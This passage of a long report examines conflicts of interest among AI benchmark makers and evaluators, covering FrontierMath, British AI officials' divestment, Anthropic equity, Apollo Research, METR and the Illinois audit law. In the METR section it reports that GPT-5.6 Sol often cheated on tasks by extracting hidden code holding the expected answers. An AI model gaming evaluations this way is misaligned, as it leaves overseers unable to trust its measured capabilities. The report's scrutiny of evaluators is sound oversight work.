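A similar drop occurred on a benchmark that OpenAI did not own. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on visual puzzles, found that the December model solved 76% of one set of puzzles, or 88% with more computing power. The released model solved 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. The change of model could therefore plausibly explain much of the FrontierMath gap. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had trained the December model on 75% of the ARC Prize benchmark's dataset but had not trained the released model directly on it.

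The gap therefore shows that the 25% score was a poor guide to the product people could use, but not that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath or lied about its score. Even in September 2025, no model had reached 25% in Epoch AI's own tests, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5 came closest at 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). But those tests may have been too strict. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text per problem because more and more of them were reaching the limit.

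### Scores on the problems OpenAI couldn't see

A better way to check whether access helped OpenAI is to compare its models' scores on problems whose solutions it had with their scores on held-out problems. Epoch AI now publishes this comparison for some models. Epoch AI divides the benchmark into Tiers 1–3, the original set, and Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI commissioned later. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

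| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI had | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI had | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on held-out problems | 42% | 55% |

In Tier 4, Epoch AI kept 20 questions from OpenAI along with their solutions, which answers Romer's objection for that part of the test.

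Neither difference in scores is statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the model scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but a rough 95% range runs from 5 points lower to 25 points higher. The data can't rule out a sizeable advantage from access.

In Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on these held-out problems, solving 50% of them and 18% of the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes this as "no evidence of over-fitting". That's fair, but a gap this wide suggests that the 20 held-out problems happened to be easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the other 28. Comparing the gap with that of a competitor's model would help separate the two effects. These results come from later models, so they don't settle what happened with o3.

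Despite OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5, from its competitor Anthropic, led the benchmark in June 2026 with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Those scores are from a corrected version of the benchmark. At launch, Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of problems contained errors, but an audit in 2026 found errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Models' rankings stayed similar, but their scores all rose. For anyone relying on the scores, these errors may well have mattered more than OpenAI's access.

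### Epoch AI's practice in 2026

In January 2025 Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. The public disclosure appears on FrontierMath's results page, which states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Some of Epoch AI's posts about new scores also give the exact number of problems in that part. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the disclosure.

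Epoch AI still works for the companies whose models it tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* page names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as past or present clients, and the projects it lists for OpenAI include the 2026 audit of FrontierMath. The page gives amounts for most large donations but not for commercial contracts, so readers can't tell how much Epoch AI depends on any one developer. Coefficient Giving donated about $26 million in 2026 alone.

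Epoch AI's contracts seem to have improved. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It reported that Grok 4 solved 2% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. This shows that a client could pay and still get a bad score, though one result doesn't prove that payment has no influence.

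Epoch AI staff tested Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician on the Tier 4 problems, entering the problems and collecting the answers themselves. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), the developers never saw the problems or the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time, though it had no limit on computing. This method prevents the developer from learning the questions, but the evaluator still has an interest in being hired again.

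Epoch AI has also changed who owns its newer tests. It owns FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in full in July 2026, and sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. The benchmark consists of problems that no mathematician has solved, so a sponsor can't be given the answers. Epoch AI committed to offering access on the same terms to everyone, but at launch OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Uniform terms prevent an exclusive deal, but one customer can still provide all the sales revenue.

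A later benchmark removes even that advantage. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, published 68 unsolved conjectures and the software for testing models on them. Answers are verified in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Any developer can practise on the test as much as OpenAI can, and a model that finds a valid proof has solved the problem however much practice it had. This works well for mathematics, where a computer can check an answer that nobody knew in advance, but many other benchmarks still need a secret answer key.

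Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. It discloses the practice but not the companies or amounts. Under the ban on auditors' direct shareholdings that PwC's partners broke, Epoch AI could not directly own any shares in a developer it tests. A single benchmark score probably has little effect on the price of those shares, but selling them would be easier than giving up work for developers.

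Besiroglu has since left Epoch AI to co-lead Mechanize, a start-up that builds benchmarks and training data for AI development, though he still advises Epoch. A cooling-off period would address moves like this, but it would be awkward in a field with so few experienced people.

ARC Prize has a smaller tie to OpenAI. It announced o3's puzzle scores at the company's December 2024 launch event, and in an April 2025 report it thanked OpenAI for credits that paid for additional testing. In the same report, the released version of o3 scored below 3% on ARC Prize's newer, harder puzzles.

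## Divestment and recusal at two British AI bodies

In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who owned shares in Anthropic, to lead its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute. Unlike Epoch AI, which decides for itself which shares it may own, Hogarth had to settle with a senior civil servant which shares he could own as chair.

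The institute tests frontier models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express. Findings like these could have cost Hogarth money if he had kept his shares.

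### What Hogarth gave up

The public first learned of Ian Hogarth's agreement from a note at the end of the UK government's press release on his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The note mentioned sales of personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (general-purpose AI systems) or safety tools for them, but it did not name the companies.

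*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology last updated in February 2025, names the four investments that Hogarth and the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, agreed fell within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, the AI safety start-up Conjecture, the AI security company Lakera, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. He sold his shares in the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department considered it out of scope.

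He did not sell his stake in Stability AI, but arranged to receive no personal financial gain from it. The department has not published how this arrangement works. If he could still get back his original investment, he would have stood to lose that money if the company failed.

Hogarth also agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information from the job with his outside interests.

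### A sale at yesterday's price

Shares in a private company can take months to sell, because the seller has to find a buyer and may need the company's consent. Meanwhile, an official who is selling shares starts work, sees confidential information and makes decisions that could move the price. The department therefore fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, so that he would not benefit from anything that happened afterwards.

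Suppose an official's stake is worth £100,000 on the day she is appointed and £400,000 when she sells it a year later. With the price fixed, she receives £100,000 instead of £400,000, and the buyer gains the difference. If she published a damning report just before the sale and the shares fell by 5%, she would still receive £100,000, whereas an ordinary seller would lose £20,000.

The department later set a slightly different condition for Matt Clifford, another technology investor, when he became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. He had to sell his own stake in Faculty at "no more than" its value when he signed. The difference matters if the shares fall, because he could then sell for less than that value.

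| Value of the stake at sale (£100,000 on appointment) | Ordinary sale | Fixed price | Price cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| £400,000 | £400,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| £50,000 | £50,000 | £100,000, if a buyer will pay it | £50,000 |

A cap stops the official from profiting, but she can still lose money if the shares fall, so she has a reason to avoid harming the company until they are sold. A fixed price removes that reason too, but only if a buyer has already committed to paying it, since few people would otherwise pay £100,000 for shares worth £50,000. The published summary of Hogarth's agreement does not cover what would have happened if the shares had fallen.

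It also matters who the buyer is, because the buyer gains the £300,000 that the official gives up. If the buyer were her business partner, the discount would benefit someone whose fortunes she cared about. The department has not disclosed who bought Hogarth's shares, or the amounts or dates of the sales. There is no sign that anyone close to him bought them, but outsiders can't check.

Even so, the fixed price is stricter than the NIH divestment rule, which made senior scientists sell, but at the market price. The difference can be large in AI. Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering branch, received an American certificate of divestiture for his shares in Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, on 18 December 2025, seven months into the job. Four days later his department announced a further agreement to use xAI's technology, and he later sold his stake for $24 million, according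 to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*. The timing doesn't show that the agreement raised the price. Under Hogarth's terms, any such rise would hardly have mattered, because Michael would have received only what the shares were worth when he took office.

Some good candidates may refuse these terms because they don't want to give up gains of this size, especially for a temporary job. Hogarth accepted, but one case doesn't show how many other investors would.

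### What Hogarth kept

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell investments in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to step back from any direct economic interest in those companies, except where he was only a passive minority investor in a fund.

Recusal removed less of the conflict here than a sale would have. Hogarth's colleagues at Plural could still invest in AI companies, and he still had reason to want the firm to do well. But making him leave Plural would have meant asking him to give up his career for a post with a listed term of two and a half years.

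He declared other investments, and the department placed no conditions on them or on his wife's investments because it judged them all unrelated to the institute's work. The register omits the companies' names, so readers have to trust the department's judgment about where the institute's scope ends, which is harder when so many companies use AI. The 2023 press release included a promise of regular checks as the taskforce's work developed, but the register does not include any results.

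The published summary also mentions no waiting period before Hogarth could buy AI shares again or work for a developer. Clifford's terms as adviser included a short one. For ten weeks after leaving the role, he had to stay out of all investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the venture capital firm he ran, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*.

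### The testers and the empty chair

Much less is public about the people who do the testing. The institute has roughly 100 employees, some of whom came from technology companies and may still own shares in them. The government does not appear to have published conflict-of-interest rules specifically for these staff, or figures on how many have sold shares or recused themselves. A chair can influence which models the institute tests and what it publishes, but testers also use their judgment, so their finances matter too.

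Clifford also sat on the institute's advisory board from November 2023. The department's register lists 15 conditions for his later job as adviser but none for the board seat.

Hogarth's listed term as chair ended on 9 December 2025, and the government does not seem to have announced an extension or a successor. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), the institute named Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-time government adviser, as its director in August 2026. He replaced an interim director rather than Hogarth, so it is unclear whether anyone now holds the chair or would have to accept the same terms.

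Parliament has had some trouble questioning the institute too. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that the Commons committee he chairs had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation until September, when the institute proposed a date on which the committee's members were away.

### Clifford's two jobs

In September 2026 Clifford took a job at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. He had chaired it since July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. ARIA does not evaluate AI models, but it does buy AI services, including from Anthropic. The danger was that he might favour his employer in funding or purchasing, or pass on useful information.

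According to The Stack, he would lead Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America. He had no Anthropic shares, as far as the published documents show, but his new salary gave him a financial interest in the company that divestment could not remove. The American criminal statute on officials' conflicts of interest would have treated his employer's financial interests as his own.

The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told the Commons science committee that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August agreed safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and would not use information he obtained at ARIA to the company's advantage.

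Clifford's Anthropic role became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the overlap "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) quotes him as saying he did not want the new role to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work.

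### Could recusal have worked?

Anthropic argued that Clifford would have little opportunity to favour it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* that ARIA's executives made the decisions about procurement and spending on individual programmes. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the company also described an "ethical wall" around its commercial talks with ARIA, which involved outside lawyers and which Clifford could not see. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

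The government argued that it had followed the normal procedure. McDonald said that keeping such safeguards under review was standard practice, and that the safeguards were meant to let Clifford carry out his full responsibilities as chair.

Onwurah pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds relates to AI or uses it. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant for recusal to resolve. McDonald did not identify such a case in his reply, though he had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process.

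I think Onwurah has the better argument. Recusal suits occasional conflicts, such as a grant application from an old colleague. At ARIA, a decision to fund a cheaper way of training AI could affect Anthropic even if the company had no part in the project. If Clifford had stepped aside from every such decision, ARIA would often have lacked its chair. Under a narrower reading of the rule, he would have decided matters that affected his employer. The ethical wall covered only the contract, not these broader decisions. Executives may also find it awkward to drop a supplier that employs the chair of their board, even if he never mentions it.

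The government asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor, and tightened the rules for those two months. He now had to stay out of discussions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with the company, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. The ban on partnerships is easier to verify than recusal, because outsiders who spotted even one new partnership would know that ARIA had broken it. But the ban also limited ARIA's choice of partners because of Clifford's conflict.

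### How long, how visible and how much on trust

| | Hogarth's agreement | Clifford's August plan | Clifford's transition plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main remedy | Selling shares at a fixed price | Recusal | Recusal and no new partnerships with Anthropic |
| Duration | From June 2023, with a listed term to December 2025 | From August until his resignation in September 2026 | Until 6 November 2026 |
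| What the public could see | An outline on appointment, later the companies' names | A brief description when he took the job | The full list of safeguards, in a letter of 18 September |
| What outsiders took on trust | Buyers, sums, sale dates and the Stability AI arrangement | The assessment, and whether he stayed out of the right decisions | Whether he followed the rules, since ARIA reported to the department |

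A single sale of shares removes a conflict, and one document can prove the sale, though the department has not published one for Hogarth. Recusal has to be repeated at every meeting, and the colleagues best placed to notice a failure may not want to report it.

Earlier publication might have helped Clifford. Officials knew about the conflict a month before the public did. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked the government to publish its assessment and explain how far it had considered appearances. McDonald's letter summarises the August safeguards but does not include the assessment. A year earlier, ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs, had published a formal letter about former prime minister Rishi Sunak becoming a paid adviser to Anthropic (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025).

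### American officials who kept their stakes

The United States has instead granted waivers that let some officials working on AI policy keep their investments. These officials do not test models, but their decisions can affect the whole industry.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. He was a special government employee, a category limited to 130 days' work a year and subject to looser ethics rules, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025). He and the firm sold over $200 million of crypto assets. A White House waiver of 5 March 2025 let him work on crypto policy while keeping his remaining crypto holdings, which were under 3.8% of his investments, according to the waiver. Warren quotes it at length in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

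The White House reasoned that such a small share was "not so substantial" as to affect his integrity, the same legal test that the FDA applies to some of its advisers. Using a percentage makes some sense, since losing $10,000 matters less to a rich person, but it allows very large stakes. At 3.8%, an official with $500 million invested could keep $19 million in the industry, and a 5% fall would cost her $950,000. Warren also noted that the public could not verify the 3.8%, because Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential.

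A second waiver covered AI. In a memo posted in June 2025, the White House described Sacks as selling his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta (Axios, 2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, and quoted the government ethics expert Kathleen Clark calling his waivers a "sham". Hogarth also stayed at his venture firm, but had to keep out of its decisions on companies within his remit and sell his own shares in three of them. By July 2026 Sacks had left the post and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

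Robert Hayes, a former executive at xAI, received a waiver in November 2025 to keep 22,100 of the company's shares while serving as acting chief AI officer at the US patent office. His job includes helping to write intellectual property policy, according to Jacobin's *Elon Musk’s Grok Has Friends in High Places* (2026), which drew on ethics records obtained by the news site The Lever. To judge how significant the stake was, readers would also need to know its value and how much of his wealth it represented.

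## Laboratory staff, Apollo Research and METR

Hogarth owned AI shares before the government hired him and could sell them when he took the job. Many people who test frontier models work for the developers, which pay their staff partly in equity. Among outside evaluators, Apollo Research charges developers for its evaluations, while METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) refuses their money and relies mainly on donations. All these evaluators depend on the companies they judge, at least for access to models.

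### Equity for people who judge safety

When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models, a critic publicly asked why he was comfortable taking equity. The critic argued that anyone whose findings might show a model to be unsafe should make sure they won't lose huge sums by saying so. The critic thought such people should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies too, but considered this less urgent because staff have much more influence over their own employer's value.

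Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Equity might bias an employee's view of the risks, or lead an employee who saw the risks clearly to favor shareholders' interests anyway. But he did not want to turn down so much money lightly. He could donate some of it, and he cared about financial security, his family and the freedom to choose his next job. He decided to accept the equity for now, keep his finances secure enough that he could comfortably lose it, and give it up later if his role or his view of the conflict changed.

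This plan is weak because the person with the conflict decides when it has become too serious. Waiting can also make the decision harder. If a $200,000 stake grows to $2 million, giving it up costs ten times as much, and the conflict is more serious. Another Anthropic employee in the discussion had not yet had an opportunity to sell any shares. Agreeing on cash instead of equity when the person is hired would be easier.

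That employee defended holding equity, saying its value had never noticeably influenced them when they argued for choices that would cost Anthropic money. They thought friends, colleagues and a stable, high-status job distorted their judgment far more. A sceptic replied that people don't notice everything that sways them, and the employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably not believe them.

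Moore's valuation experiment supports both sides. Agents greatly underestimated their own bias, so an employee's failure to notice any is weak evidence of impartiality. But agents paid a flat fee were also biased, which suggests that paying safety staff in cash would still leave some bias.

Giving the shares to charity doesn't necessarily reduce the conflict either. The employee had made a legally binding pledge to donate half, and said that Anthropic matched relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their equity. If someone with $2 million of shares pledged half and the company matched the gift in shares, a 5% fall in the share price would lose the employee $50,000 and the charities $200,000. Without the pledge, the employee would lose $100,000 and the charities nothing. The pledge halves the employee's personal stake but increases the total amount that depends on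 Anthropic's success, so an employee who cares about those charities may still have a conflict.

The employee acknowledged this source of bias but said that refusing equity would barely reduce it, because colleagues planned to give much larger sums to similar causes. This is a fair reason to expect little from one person's divestment, but it also gives outsiders reason to be more sceptical, since an employee who owned no shares could still want the company to prosper for the sake of colleagues' donations.

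Equity has one advantage, because a warning is more believable when it costs the speaker money. One participant thought this might work inside a company, where everyone would lose money together. It may not work with the public, because many people assume that talk of human extinction is good for an AI company's business.

Carlsmith also discussed company-wide rules under which developers could stop giving equity to anyone, or pay only their safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay comparable. Paying safety staff less overall would push researchers who care about both safety and money towards making models more capable. Anthropic had adopted neither option when he wrote, and no frontier developer appears to have published a rule that stops evaluators' pay from depending on the launch of the models they test.

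### A survey of 16 employees

Even with cash salaries, a developer's staff would depend on the company whose model they were judging. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer higher than "unlikely", the lowest option. Anthropic asked them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

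METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest answer also covered any probability below 50%, so 16 people could all choose it and still see a substantial risk. Anthropic had told respondents it would use the survey to rule a higher level of danger in or out, and had followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think these follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

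Nothing in the review suggests that equity affected the answers. But the people who designed the survey, answered it and interpreted the results all worked for the company that wanted to sell the model. Some of these problems were found only by an outsider with access to the questions.

### Apollo Research's fees

Apollo Research tests AI systems for behaviour that could lead to catastrophe. It generally asks developers to pay the market rate for this work, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Its summary of its internal policy contains four rules:

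- It does not accept work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It does not accept other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses anyone considered to have a financial interest in the organisation from that evaluation.
- It does not accept work that would misrepresent its research.

The ban on other grants stops a developer from paying an ordinary fee for the report and then rewarding a favorable one with a donation. Charging the market rate also helps, because an inflated fee would work as a gift. But the market rate is hard to establish when there are only a few evaluators and developers.

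Apollo Research justifies charging fees by comparing itself with larger, established industries, and says other ways of paying may become promising as the field develops. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, since the polluting factories in Gujarat also paid their auditors. But fees have a practical advantage, because a group that earns its own income is less vulnerable if donors change their minds. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

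Even when its fee doesn't depend on the result, Apollo hopes for more work from the same developer. Recusing individual staff does not remove this conflict, because the whole organisation has a stake in getting that work.

The recusal rule is also hard to assess from outside. Apollo's summary does not define a financial interest or set a de minimis threshold, so it isn't clear whether a tester with $500 in a technology fund would have to step aside. The summary also doesn't specify who decides.

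Apollo starts new projects at the highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify sharing them more widely. This makes sense for research that could help someone build a dangerous system. But as with the unpublished drug trials in Oostrom's study, readers who see only some of an evaluator's findings can't know whether those findings are typical.

### METR's donors

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and became independent in 2023. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations and reviews. According to METR's description of its finances, it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

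METR's rule on donations from developers' employees has become stricter. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to such donations as long as they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. Its *Why donate?* now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

METR's *Updates* announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Under the old limit, employees could have supplied up to about $35 million of a sum that size, much of it perhaps from selling shares in the companies METR evaluates. A damaging report could have made METR's donors poorer. The phrase "at the direction of" also stops an employee from sending the money through a charitable fund.

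The published wording mentions employees but not former employees or outside investors, so a donor could still own shares in a developer. METR also needs a lot of money because it competes for researchers with companies that pay extremely well. Its staff may hope to work for those companies later, and a ban on donations doesn't address that.

### What free access is worth

Developers give METR a large amount of free use of their models. If a developer ended this free use because of a critical report, METR's donors could probably pay for the use instead.

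An evaluator depends on the developer for early access to a model that isn't on sale. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version of the model without some of its usual restrictions, access to its raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company (METR, 2026). A developer can refuse to provide any of these. The earlier statement *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access, and that METR did not yet have them.

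METR relies on developers' cooperation for most of the model evaluations it lists. Of the 15 from March 2023 to September 2026, it labels 12 as partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR sometimes tests other released models without the developer's help, but it can't examine unreleased models that way.

An evaluator who wanted to please a developer would have plenty of opportunity. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways.

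| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. OpenAI might have preferred a high figure, which helps to sell a model, or a low one, which suggests that the model needs fewer safeguards. By publishing all three, METR let readers see how much the result depended on its choice.

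METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It based its conclusion that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores. METR had no financial tie to OpenAI, but it relied on the company for those scores.

### The right to block a report

METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for the same evaluation, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. In a note, METR said both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of this review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

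Anthropic had even broader power over METR's review of the February risk report. It could veto publication, but it did not use the veto or ask for redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

A veto can affect a report even if nobody uses it, because an evaluator may soften the text in advance to avoid a dispute. The agreement with Anthropic helped guard against outright suppression by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was carrying out a review. If the review had not appeared, outsiders could have asked why. A company can suppress a bad result much more easily if it can also keep the evaluation's existence secret.

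The Anthropic review is good evidence that METR can criticise a company on which it depends. METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion, and Anthropic was expected to correct its description of the survey. But METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. The review does not show what would happen if METR had to tell a company that its next model was too dangerous to release, which is harder than telling it that it has argued badly for a correct conclusion.

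### Do outside evaluators serve the developers?

Critics worry that evaluators give AI companies a reputation for openness but have little power to restrain them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and face potential conflicts of interest. In September 2026 six large technology companies signed a voluntary document that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, though the companies can still choose which one.

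Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested METR for this kind of role earlier that month. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has given heavily to AI safety. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. David Sacks, whose own AI investments had needed a White House waiver, was among the critics.

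Some of the ties are personal. An online critic noted that the foundation Open Philanthropy had apparently recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. The critic concluded that METR was not truly independent, but could not think of a better-placed organisation to do the work.

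METR defends its hiring in much the same way as the FDA defends using experts with industry ties. METR argues that developers' safety claims increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so it needs staff who might otherwise work for those developers. This argument is persuasive up to a point, since someone who didn't know how AI researchers use these models would have had more trouble finding the survey's flaws.

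METR argues that developers will share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and that informal pilots let both sides learn what works before anyone sets up formal oversight. Some evidence supports this. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks on each of two projects testing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, work that a complete outsider could not have done. They found new vulnerabilities each time, according to METR's summaries.

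The drawback is that METR's staff can't speak freely about what they learn. Under METR's confidentiality policy, they should base comments about developers only on public information and avoid sweeping comparisons of developers' capabilities outside official communications. An evaluator who thinks one company is much more careless than another therefore can't simply say so.

Evaluators also need developers' employees to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right,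 employees who fear for their jobs are likely to tell evaluators less, and evaluators may not know what they have missed.

### Checking the evaluators' own rules

Neither Apollo's published norms nor METR's public summary of its conflict policy names an outside body that checks whether staff declare their interests or recuse themselves. METR has obtained an outside certificate, SOC 2 Type I, and Apollo is working towards several. METR's certificate concerns information security, so an auditor could grant it without learning whether staff own shares in OpenAI.

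METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. Neither its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol nor its review of Anthropic's February report contains a declaration of staff members' financial interests. Both explain the developer's right to review the text, which may well be the more important conflict.

When there is no declaration, readers can't tell whether nobody had a conflict to disclose or someone forgot to report one, as most of the sampled partners at PwC had done. A statement that no one who worked on the evaluation held shares in the developer would at least give outsiders a claim to check.

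## The Illinois audit law and proposed standards for AI auditors

Neither Apollo Research nor METR has to tell the public which of its staff own shares in the companies they test. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

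Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The European Union has a voluntary code for developers and draft rules for expert evaluators. Some evaluators have written a voluntary standard for themselves, and a large group of researchers has proposed stricter rules than any of these.

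### What the Illinois auditors will check

The bill passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, counting affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year.

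From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

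The auditor checks whether the company has followed its plan and met related duties, such as summarising its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, but doesn't have to decide whether its models are safe. The company writes the plan, including the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, so a company with lax thresholds could follow them and get a good report.

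The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, explain the methods and describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why.

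State officials may not see much more than the public does. The Act gives them the report on request, but subject to the same redactions. Another provision exempts any unredacted reports they have from freedom of information requests, so legislators may have expected them to obtain some.

### Testing the independence clause

The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results".

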